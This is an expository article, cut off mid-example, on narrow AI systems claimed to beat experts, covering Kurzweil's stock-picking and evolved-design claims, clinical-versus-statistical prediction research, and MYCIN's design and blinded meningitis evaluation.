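# Narrow AI systems that outperform experts: medical diagnosis, stock picking and evolved circuits

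## What a narrow system is, and what it means to beat an expert

A narrow system is a program built or trained for one kind of task that cannot do others. A chess program, for example, cannot read an X-ray. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have claimed since at least the 1990s that some narrow systems already do their task better than professionals, and that the makers of these systems often cannot explain why the results are good. Common examples are programs that diagnose disease, algorithms that pick stocks, and electronic circuits designed by simulated evolution rather than by an engineer.

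The three examples differ in how easily their results can be checked. A doctor can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, and an engineer can measure a circuit on a bench, but an investor has to wait for prices to move and may still wonder whether the result was luck. What nobody can explain also differs from case to case, so a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the others.

### The three examples as an argument

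In the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) listed diagnosing certain medical conditions and buying and selling stocks among the narrow domains in which computers already exceeded human intelligence, along with chess and guiding cruise missiles. A later chapter gives an engineering example, though it involves jet engines rather than circuits. Researchers at General Electric had used simulated evolution to find engine designs that met the constraints more precisely than conventional methods did. Kurzweil wrote that the results of such methods often surprise their designers, and that the knowledge inside a trained program is "difficult to interpret". He was more guarded about stocks in the body of the book. When an imaginary reader asks whether evolved investment programs are really better than people, he calls the question "controversial" for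 the time being, and his evidence on performance is that several large funds using such techniques appear to be doing better than traditional ones. But he confidently predicts that it will soon be apparent that leaving such decisions to people is a mistake.

In a discussion printed in Partisan Review (2000) as the *Information Technology Symposium*, a speaker claims without hedging that evolved trading rules "can outperform experienced human analysts". The speaker is Kurzweil, since on the preceding page he introduces the rules as the work of his own project, FatKat (Financial Accelerating Transactions from Kurzweil Adaptive Technologies). A million simulated investors, each with its own rules, compete on market data. The program drops those that fail to exceed market averages and breeds the rest, repeating this for thousands of generations over weeks of computing. Kurzweil adds that even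 the people who programmed the process cannot predict what the last generation will do.

Kurzweil was describing his own product, and he gave no returns for it. Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a mailing-list post about a Kurzweil talk, noted that Kurzweil had not mentioned whether the programs made real trades or, if they did, how successfully. More than six years later, Duhigg (2006), in *A Smarter Computer to Pick Stocks*, a New York Times article, still called FatKat a new hedge fund, so the claim of 2000 is unlikely to have rested on a long record with clients' money.

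All three cases appear in a later book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but Kurzweil never joins them into one argument. In diagnosis, he describes MYCIN, a 1970s program for infectious diseases that matched physicians in a test, and programs that were reading electrocardiograms and Pap smears by 2005. "Pick stocks" is a label in a cartoon, on one of the discarded signs naming things that only people could once do, and Kurzweil gives no evidence for it. He uses the evolved circuit as a warning, since an experimenter tried to evolve an oscillator and instead got a radio that picked up the hum of a nearby computer.

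Other writers used the circuit example alone and more favourably. Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing* credits John Koza, a consulting professor at Stanford, with evolved circuits, antennas and controllers that perform at least as well as patented designs. Others in the same period were sceptical. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* grants that simulated evolution is a superb tool for open-ended exploration, but argues that it has no special advantage over its competitors in deliberate, long-haul engineering design. The paper draws this conclusion from how the method works and states that it is not an empirical assessment, and the favourable writers also offered little measurement to support their general claim.

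### How narrow systems arrive at an output

Kurzweil defines narrow AI as artificial intelligence that performs a specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". By this definition, a diagnostic program that does worse than doctors is not narrow AI, and "narrow AI matches the experts" is true regardless of test results. A safer definition would specify only the system's scope and leave its performance to be tested.

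A narrow system can be useless outside its scope. Time quotes a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that MYCIN, if given a bicycle with a flat tire, would do "its best to find you an antibiotic." Large language models are general-purpose models trained on text, so they are not narrow systems in this sense, although researchers can compare one with specialists on a single task.

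Narrow systems reach their answers in quite different ways, and the differences bear on what anyone can later explain.

An expert system reasons with if-then rules taken from human specialists. According to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, a text for a mid-1980s exhibit, such a system has hundreds or thousands of rules, which come from conversations with experts. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* describes the interviewing behind MYCIN's 500 or so rules as painstaking. Somebody chose every rule and could in principle give a reason for it. A system for a garage, for example, might have the rule "if the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is probably flat." The user enters the facts, and the program applies the rules whose "if" part fits them. Each conclusion becomes a new fact that can trigger further rules, until the program reaches a recommendation.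 Experts are rarely certain, so many systems give each rule a strength and combine the evidence. In Kurzweil's example, a dark spot on a scan suggests cancer, but its shape, location and contrast all change the odds.

A learned model is a program whose decision procedure is fitted to data rather than written by a person. An early case was Induce, which, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, learned to recognise a dozen soybean diseases from hundreds of examples. The most common kind today is the neural network. Each of its simulated neurons takes in numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, …, multiplies each by a connection strength w₁, w₂, w₃, …, and adds up the products. In the simple version that Kurzweil describes, the neuron sends a signal onward only if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … exceeds a threshold. Layers of such neurons feed one another, and the last layer gives the answer. No expert supplies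 the connection strengths. They start out random, so the first answers are random too. Over a great many examples, training strengthens the connections that favoured the right answer and weakens those that favoured a wrong one. Kurzweil's own speech-recognition team used a related statistical method. They did not program in the fact that English has about 44 basic sounds, and the program extracted its regularities from thousands of hours of transcribed speech.

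A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps, mutates and recombines the best-scoring candidates over many generations. Koza, in *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms*, credits the method to a 1975 book by John Holland. To design a jet engine, an engineer first writes its parameters (more than a hundred) as a string of digits. The computer generates thousands of random strings, runs each one through an engine simulation, and scores it with a rule called the fitness function, which can measure fuel consumption, speed or whatever else the engineer cares about. The best strings survive, pairs of survivors exchange pieces to make offspring, a few digits change at random, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

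The designer's wishes enter a genetic algorithm only through the fitness function. Kurzweil retells a case of Koza's in which an evolved program for stacking blocks met every stated requirement but took 2,319 moves, because the requirements did not include using few moves. A genetic algorithm can produce solutions in many forms, such as a one-line trading rule, the wiring of a neural network, or a physical circuit, and some of these are far easier to understand than others.

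### What "outperforms experts" leaves open

Saying that a system outperforms experts means little without specifying the task, the comparator (the person, group or method it is tested against), the measure and the conditions. Kurzweil raises the difficulty of choosing a comparator when he asks whether a human level of composing music means Beethoven or the average person.

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 200 wrist X-rays, half of which show a fracture, and gives the same images to several kinds of reader.

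| Reader | Fractures found (of 100) | Healthy wrists cleared (of 100) | Total right (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 84 | 92 | 176 |
| Average emergency doctor | 90 | 74 | 164 |
| Best specialist | 93 | 91 | 184 |
| Two specialists conferring | 95 | 95 | 190 |

On total right answers the program beats the average emergency doctor by 12 and loses to the best specialist by 8. "Program outperforms doctors" and "specialist outperforms program" are both accurate reports of one afternoon's work. A hospital with no specialist on duty at night should care about the first comparison, while a hospital thinking of replacing its specialist should care about the second. (A comparison that would often matter more, the emergency doctor alone against the same doctor using the program, is missing from the table altogether.)

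The choice of measure can also reverse the result. The program misses 16 fractures and the average doctor misses 10. If a missed fracture is much worse than an unnecessary plaster cast, the program ranks last of the four.

Whether a system beats an expert can depend on what information the expert has. Grinnell College's *Current State-of-the-Art* describes an expert system that the college used to place incoming students in mathematics and computer science courses. When only transcripts and standardised tests were available, the system did a better job than the faculty. Once the students were on campus and could be interviewed, the same faculty were clearly better. Many tests of diagnostic programs resemble the first comparison, because the doctor gets the same record as the program but doesn't see the patient.

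Kurzweil's sentence about trading rules looks weaker in light of these four questions. The task, predicting the stock market and investing accordingly, is clear enough. The selection step compares the simulated investors with market averages, but the claim is about experienced human analysts, who may well do worse than the average. He names no measure, such as profit or profit adjusted for risk. The simulated investors compete on market data inside a computer, and nothing in his account shows that any of the million ever bought a share. The claim may still be true, but a reader has no way to check it.

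Evolved circuits are usually compared with existing designs rather than with a person at work. When Koza's evolved designs equal patented ones, they match what an engineer produced earlier, perhaps under other constraints and with older tools. That is a respectable test, since a patent is a public record of what a skilled person thought worth protecting, but it differs from giving an engineer the same problem today and comparing the results.

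### Three meanings of "cannot explain"

The second half of the claim is just as imprecise. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) describes some of the most capable narrow systems as black boxes, "illegible even to their programmers". Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?* notes that people mean different things when they ask for an explanation of an algorithm's results, and attributes much of the frustration in such discussions to this. It helps to distinguish three meanings when discussing diagnosis, stock picking and evolved circuits.

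An unreadable procedure is a decision procedure too large or tangled for a person to follow. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call this inscrutability and define it in terms of rules that are too complex and too numerous, a definition Strandburg (2019) quotes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*. Large learned models are the obvious example. Kurzweil writes that a network may recognise Sally's face very well, but nothing in it states that she has deep-set eyes and a narrow, upturned nose. He adds that people are in much the same position. A baseball player steps back for a high ball but cannot state the rule he is following, so an inability to explain does not by itself distinguish the program from the professional it is supposed to beat.

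An unjustified rule is one that anyone can read, but whose reason for working is unrecorded or unknown. Suppose an evolved trading program buys any share that has risen on three Tuesdays in a row. The rule is easy to follow, but it does not show whether the pattern reflects some habit of investors or an accident in the data. *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms* argues that algorithms are very efficient at finding such patterns and "utterly useless in judging whether the discovered patterns are meaningful". Selbst and Barocas argue that learning why a model's rules are what they are requires studying how people developed the model, as well as the model itself. The two problems can also occur together. A strategist at the bank HSBC complained to Duhigg that it is "not always intuitive or clear" why a trading system latches onto certain data, which could be a complaint about either problem.

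A device has an unknown mechanism when engineers have measured its behaviour but have not identified the physical cause. The standard example is Adrian Thompson's evolved chip circuit of the 1990s. An engineer can know every connection in such a device and still not know which electrical effect produces its behaviour. Finding out takes experiments on the device itself.

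## Why a fixed procedure can beat a professional

Psychologists were comparing professionals with fixed procedures long before modern neural networks existed. A fixed procedure, such as an equation, a table or a computer program, always gives the same answer to the same facts. Psychologists call these answers mechanical predictions. They call it clinical prediction when a person considers the facts and decides.

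*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison between professionals and fixed procedures back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

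In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a correction turned the one apparent exception into a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with rough ties in the other 65. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33–47% of studies and the clinicians in 6–16%.

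A win in this count means a difference large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% of cases right against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Grove and Meehl looked for something the eight clinical wins had in common, hoping to find an area in which clinicians excel, but found nothing. Nearly half of the studies were ties, so "at least as good" is a more accurate summary of the formulas' overall record than "better".

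### Where a judge loses accuracy

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Suppose a doctor predicts how long each of several hundred patients will live, from the same few cues each time (age, blood pressure, some test results). A statistician then fits two linear formulas to those cues. One predicts how long the patients actually lived, and the other predicts what the doctor said. The doctor's accuracy is

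r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

where every term is a correlation, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

- r is the correlation between the doctor's judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them, and measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the doctor's judgements and the formula fitted to those judgements. It falls below 1 if the doctor judges the same case differently on different days, or uses the cues in a way that a linear formula cannot capture.
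- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and measures how well the doctor's weighting of the cues matches the right one.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the doctor knows something useful that the formulas leave out.

For a doctor with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, the second half of the equation is zero, and r = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38. A formula fitted to the doctor's own judgements has the same imperfect weights but applies them identically every time, so Rs becomes 1 and the accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best linear formula would score 0.60. In this example, the doctor loses 0.16 to inconsistency and only 0.06 to wrong weights.

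Extra knowledge can make up the difference, but it takes a lot. With these numbers, C would have to be about 0.28 for the doctor to equal the copy, and about 0.39 to equal the best formula.

### Formulas that copy a judge, and equal weights

Lewis Goldberg tested such copies in 1970. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and had 861 patients whose diagnosis was known from fuller information. He then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, 26 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist they came from. (Grove and Meehl say that all 29 did.)

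The formula may do better because it applies the judge's knowledge consistently. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this by generating ten thousand formulas with random weights for each task. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five data sets.

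| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
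| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the copies, which suggests that the judges' weights held little wisdom beyond knowing which way each cue points. Equal weights beat the judges and their copies in every row, and in three of the four rows with a figure they also beat weights that a statistician had fitted to data. (The 0.19 for faculty ratings is shakier than it looks, since the admissions committee's scores were usable for only 23 of the 111 students.)

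Equal weights do well because most sensible weightings rank cases in nearly the same order. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y give more weight to different cues, but their results still correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights, by contrast, reflect chance patterns in the data unless there are perhaps 15 or 20 cases per cue. The cues do need to be on a common scale first. It makes no sense to add a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5, and this may be why unweighted sums of raw scores did relatively badly in the pooled studies.

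Experts are still necessary. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that one has to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and people are good at the first part. Dawes describes a study of Hodgkin's disease in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

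Dawes knew of one published case, from finance, in which formulas that copied experts' judgments did not beat the experts. Loan officers at American banks tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, and the formulas copying them were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and ran the analysis again, most of the formulas were more accurate than the officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

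### When people become real experts

Some professionals are very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when professionals' intuition is reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes the same view as a consensus since the 1990s: expertise exists, but it develops only under certain conditions.

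The first condition is a regular environment, in which observable cues have a stable relation to what happens next. The second is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. In one study, they could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Careful interviews identified the cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

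The ellipses in the last row of the table are another favourable case. The experimenters computed each ellipse's value from its size, shape and greyness, and told people the right answer after every trial. People reached 0.84, far above the judges in the other rows.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

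"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that algorithms clearly outperform people in two very different kinds of environment. In the first, the regularities are weak, and people miss the faint cues or apply them inconsistently. In the second, outcomes are highly predictable and nearly everyone is right nearly all the time, but people do worse than the algorithm because their attention occasionally lapses. The studies in Meehl's tradition don't clearly show clinicians missing a strong cue that the algorithm used. People usually find strong cues if they have enough experience and quick feedback.

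### Search and memory

Two other advantages of machines do not appear in the lens equation, because it takes the options and the cues as given.

One reason is that a program can consider more options than a professional. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. This is fast, and good enough when the commander has seen many fires, but it leaves out any plan that does not resemble something familiar. A program can score every option in a small problem, and in a large one it can score thousands that no professional would have considered. This advantage depends on scoring being fast and accurate. If the scores are unreliable, a search through thousands of candidates will turn up many that scored well only by luck.

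A fixed procedure can also draw on more rare cases than a professional will ever see. A doctor who saw 100 patients a week, 45 weeks a year, for 30 years would have 135,000 visits, so a disease that turns up in one visit in 100,000 would appear about once in a career. A database of ten million visits would contain about 100 examples. Even large databases have too few cases of some kinds, though. Grove and Meehl, discussing insurance tables, point out that ten yes-or-no facts are enough to divide people into 1,024 groups, some of which will be almost empty.

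### What the theory predicts for the three cases

Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of medicine as fairly high, meaning that its regularities are fairly stable, but doctors often lack feedback. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it. Doctors should therefore be skilled at some diagnoses and poor at others, and an older review of expertise that Kahneman and Klein cite lists physicians among both the good and the bad performers. Fitting a program to cases with confirmed diagnoses supplies the feedback that doctors missed. The theory predicts that the program will match or beat doctors when somebody has already recorded the relevant facts, and that doctors will keep an advantage in finding those facts.

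The stock market has at best weak regularities, and investors tend to remove them by trading on them. Suppose Re is only 0.1. The judge from the earlier example would then score 0.06 and the best linear formula 0.10. The formula's score is more than 50% higher, but it accounts for just 1% of the variation in outcomes. A fund might still make money from such a small edge if it could repeat it over thousands of trades. In theory, then, formulas should beat people at picking stocks, but only by a small margin that is hard to tell from luck and unlikely to last. Kahneman and Klein are more pessimistic and treat the future value of an individual stock as unpredictable to a good approximation. If it were completely unpredictable, no algorithm could pick stocks well either.

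Circuit design differs from diagnosis and stock picking because the engineer has to produce something rather than predict it. A simulator or a bench test can score each candidate circuit quickly. Engineers get this quick feedback too, so according to the theory they should be real experts. If a machine outperforms them, it is probably because it searches through many candidate designs.

### Objections and replies

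Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the movies on Friday night, but someone then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with the formula, and a clinician might say that patients often have some "broken leg" of their own that the formula misses.

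Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and the clinician overrules the formula in 100 of them. They agree on the other 900, so they are right or wrong together there. If the clinician were right in 60 of the 100 disputed cases, the formula would be right in 40, and he would finish 20 ahead. Clinicians almost never finish ahead, so on the whole their overrulings can't be right more often than wrong. They remember correcting the formula's mistakes but forget the times they overruled it when it was right.

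This reply is good but incomplete, as Grove and Meehl partly concede. Clinicians also disagree with formulas because they weight the same facts badly or inconsistently, and those errors could hide a smaller number of justified overrulings. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. In the lens equation, overruling the formula because of a real broken leg adds to C, while inconsistency lowers Rs, and a single overall score combines both effects. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinicians should overrule a formula only when the case is very clear.

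The hip cast is a clear case because anyone can verify it and everybody knows what it does. Such facts are rare in predictions about parole or psychotherapy but should be more common in physical medicine. A surgeon who sees the scar from an earlier appendix operation has good reason to ignore a program that diagnoses appendicitis from pain and fever. The argument from Meehl's studies is therefore weaker for doctors than for psychologists, at least when the program's data leave out facts like the scar.

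A more common complaint is that the researchers picked the wrong experts, since averages could hide a few outstanding judges. Some people do beat a simple formula, but a hospital or a bank would need to identify them in advance. In Goldberg's data, only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat the equal-weights formula, and none beat the fitted one. In the bankruptcy study, 9 of 43 loan officers did better than the ratio of assets to liabilities.

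Others object that the formulas are not very accurate either. A dean told Dawes that it meant little for the formula to have a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings when the admissions committee had 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the formula explained 16% of the variation in those ratings and the committee 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable. He was right that a better method is worth having even if it is often wrong. But the dean had a point too, since a method can outperform experts and still be too inaccurate to rely on by itself.

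Finally, formulas go out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's experience does too, and that a formula is easier to recheck. That is a fair answer for diseases, which mostly change slowly, but it is much less reassuring for stocks, where other investors have a financial reason to find the same pattern and trade on it until it disappears. Kahneman and Klein list a low risk of such change as one of the conditions for using an algorithm.

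## Early diagnostic programs tested on past cases

From the early 1970s, researchers tested diagnostic programs on cases in which somebody had already examined the patient and written down the findings. According to the theory, this situation should suit a program best. The most famous program was MYCIN. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built it to choose drugs for blood infections, and later extended it to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating such infections before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so they must decide which microbes are likely enough, or dangerous enough, to treat for.

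### How MYCIN reached its advice

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical example of the program's if-then rules: if an organism is rod-shaped, tests negative with a standard laboratory dye and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is Bacteroides, a type of bacterium.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, for example, it tried in turn the rules that could name one. The Bacteroides rule required the organism to grow without oxygen. If nobody had entered that information, finding it became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for other rules that could supply it. It asked the user only if those rules failed, and if the user didn't know, it ignored the Bacteroides rule. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* contrasts backward chaining with forward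 chaining, which the garage system described earlier used.

Backward chaining keeps the questions relevant, but there can still be many. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session of 43 numbered questions about a 34-year-old man with meningitis. Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN asked because five of the six conditions in one of its rules already held, and this was the sixth. The user answered yes, so the rule added evidence for E. coli and three other kinds of bacteria. After a few more questions on matters such as allergies and body weight, MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin and calculated the doses. The user could type "WHY" to see the rule behind a question.

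According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the experts who supplied the rules said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The team therefore attached a certainty factor to each uncertain rule and conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). If MYCIN holds a premise at 0.8 and the rule has a strength of 0.7, the conclusion gets

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

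A premise with several conditions is only as certain as the least certain of them. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the combined certainty is X + Y(1 − X). For 0.6 and 0.5, this gives

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The second rule raises the certainty from 0.6 to 0.8, halfway to full certainty, and the order of the rules makes no difference. In the sample consultation, MYCIN assigned a certainty of 0.98 to the infection being bacterial. A rule of strength 0.75 therefore gave E. coli a certainty of 0.74 (0.98 × 0.75), and another rule raised it to 0.93.

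Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first, MYCIN subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so one contrary finding could cancel any amount of support. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. In this example, that gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or 0.995, which is well above the cutoff.

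Certainty factors look like probabilities but aren't. MYCIN gave extra weight to the bacterium Pseudomonas in burned patients partly because it is often fatal and resists most common drugs, so its certainty factor combines the likelihood of the infection with the harm of missing it. Weak evidence also adds up too quickly. Ten rules of strength 0.2 produce a certainty of 0.89, even if they all reflect the same fact. The team knew about these problems but changed the method little because the program's advice seemed good. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later recommended belief networks, a similar representation that follows probability theory.

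The exact strengths assigned to the rules mattered little. In 1979, two members of the team, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's strength to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs changed in none. Even when they allowed only strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1, the drugs changed in only three cases. One reason is that a single drug often works against many organisms. As in Dawes's work with equal weights, choosing the right facts seems to have mattered more than weighting them precisely.

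### Lessons from two unblinded studies

The team evaluated MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the project, describes the problems with the first two evaluations, both on blood infections. In the first, five infectious disease doctors at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, reviewed another 15. Both times the approval rate was about 75%. This disappointed the team, who had wanted most experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients.

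Nobody knew what a good score was, because nobody had asked the reviewers to rate human advice in the same way. The reviewers also knew that they were judging a computer. One wrote that "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge", an objection to using a computer at all. In the first study, the reviewers came from the hospital where the program was developed and might have shared its prescribing habits. The forms were also so long that some reviewers in the second study took more than a year to return them.

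A harder problem was deciding what counted as a right answer. The MYCIN team settled for expert opinion, accepting that the program would count as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if they were all wrong. Patient recovery was an unreliable measure because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. Judging the program by the microbe that the laboratory eventually found would be unfair if the microbe was a rare one that no expert would have expected.

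### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) report the third study in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten patients with meningitis from the records of a county hospital. All were difficult to diagnose. The ten had to include one to three viral cases and at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case.

MYCIN and eight people at Stanford received the same written summaries and recommended drugs for each patient. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a fellow (a more junior specialist), a resident and a medical student. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital's doctors had given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

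Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each patient, they wrote down their own choice and rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative. With ten patients and eight evaluators, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

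| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Share | Patients whose treatment most evaluators accepted (of 10) | Patients with a treatable microbe left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital's doctors | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
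| Specialist 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%, almost ten points below MYCIN. MYCIN also covered every treatable microbe while prescribing drugs sparingly. The county hospital's doctors covered every treatable microbe too, but they gave two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients, and six of those eight needed one drug or none.

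Yu and colleagues suggest that MYCIN succeeded for several reasons. It contained more detailed knowledge of meningitis than most doctors have, including information from journal articles too recent for any textbook. Rare diseases, once entered, also stayed in its knowledge base. One patient had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, a subtle clue to tuberculosis that MYCIN checked for systematically. Five of the seven uncovered microbes in the table came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis.

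MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings in 80, though people often cite this study as proof that it outperformed experts. Two equally good prescribers could easily differ by five or six ratings through luck, even if all the ratings were independent. These weren't, because they concerned only ten patients, so the margin is even less informative. The ranking also depends on the measure, since MYCIN ties with the doctors at the county hospital if we count the patients whose treatment most evaluators accepted.

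The study found a statistically significant difference (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but the hypothesis tested was that all ten prescribers were equally good. That is easy to reject when one of them is a student with 24 acceptable ratings, and rejecting it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist.

The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rejected it because they wanted to add a second drug. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the data and found that pairs of evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. They accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, so two people accepting prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

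Letsinger then scored the evaluators' own prescriptions, where he could match them to ones their colleagues had rated. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. The comparison is not quite fair, because the evaluators had the ten prescriptions in the same booklet and some may have looked at them before committing to an answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the five Stanford specialists as the limit of human ability.

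Yu and colleagues deliberately chose hard and varied cases, because ten consecutive patients might have had similar, easy infections. That is a sensible way to test a program, but it makes the 65% a poor guide to how MYCIN would do with ordinary patients. The doctors also had to work from summaries, without seeing the patients. MYCIN's own developers ran the study, and Victor Yu, the lead author, had helped write the meningitis rules. The blinding protects against most of the bias this could cause, but the developers could still have chosen a task that suited the program.

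The study supports a narrower claim than the popular one. On difficult meningitis cases, with the facts already written down, MYCIN chose drugs about as well as a good group of specialists and much better than a student. Yu and colleagues similarly wrote that the program "compares favorably" with the specialists.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, based their program on statistics about earlier patients rather than on expert rules like MYCIN's. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes how the system coded each patient's findings and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each diagnosis.

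Bayes' rule combines how common a disease is with how often it produces the symptom in question:

P(disease | symptom) = P(symptom | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(symptom)

Suppose 100 patients arrive with sudden abdominal pain, 40 with appendicitis and 60 with pain that has no serious cause. A certain symptom appears in 60% of the appendicitis patients and 15% of the others. So 24 patients with appendicitis and 9 without have the symptom, and a patient who has it has a 73% chance of appendicitis (24 of 33). A second symptom appears in 75% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others. If the two symptoms are unrelated within each group, 18 patients with appendicitis and 1.8 without will have both, and a patient with both has a 91% chance of appendicitis.

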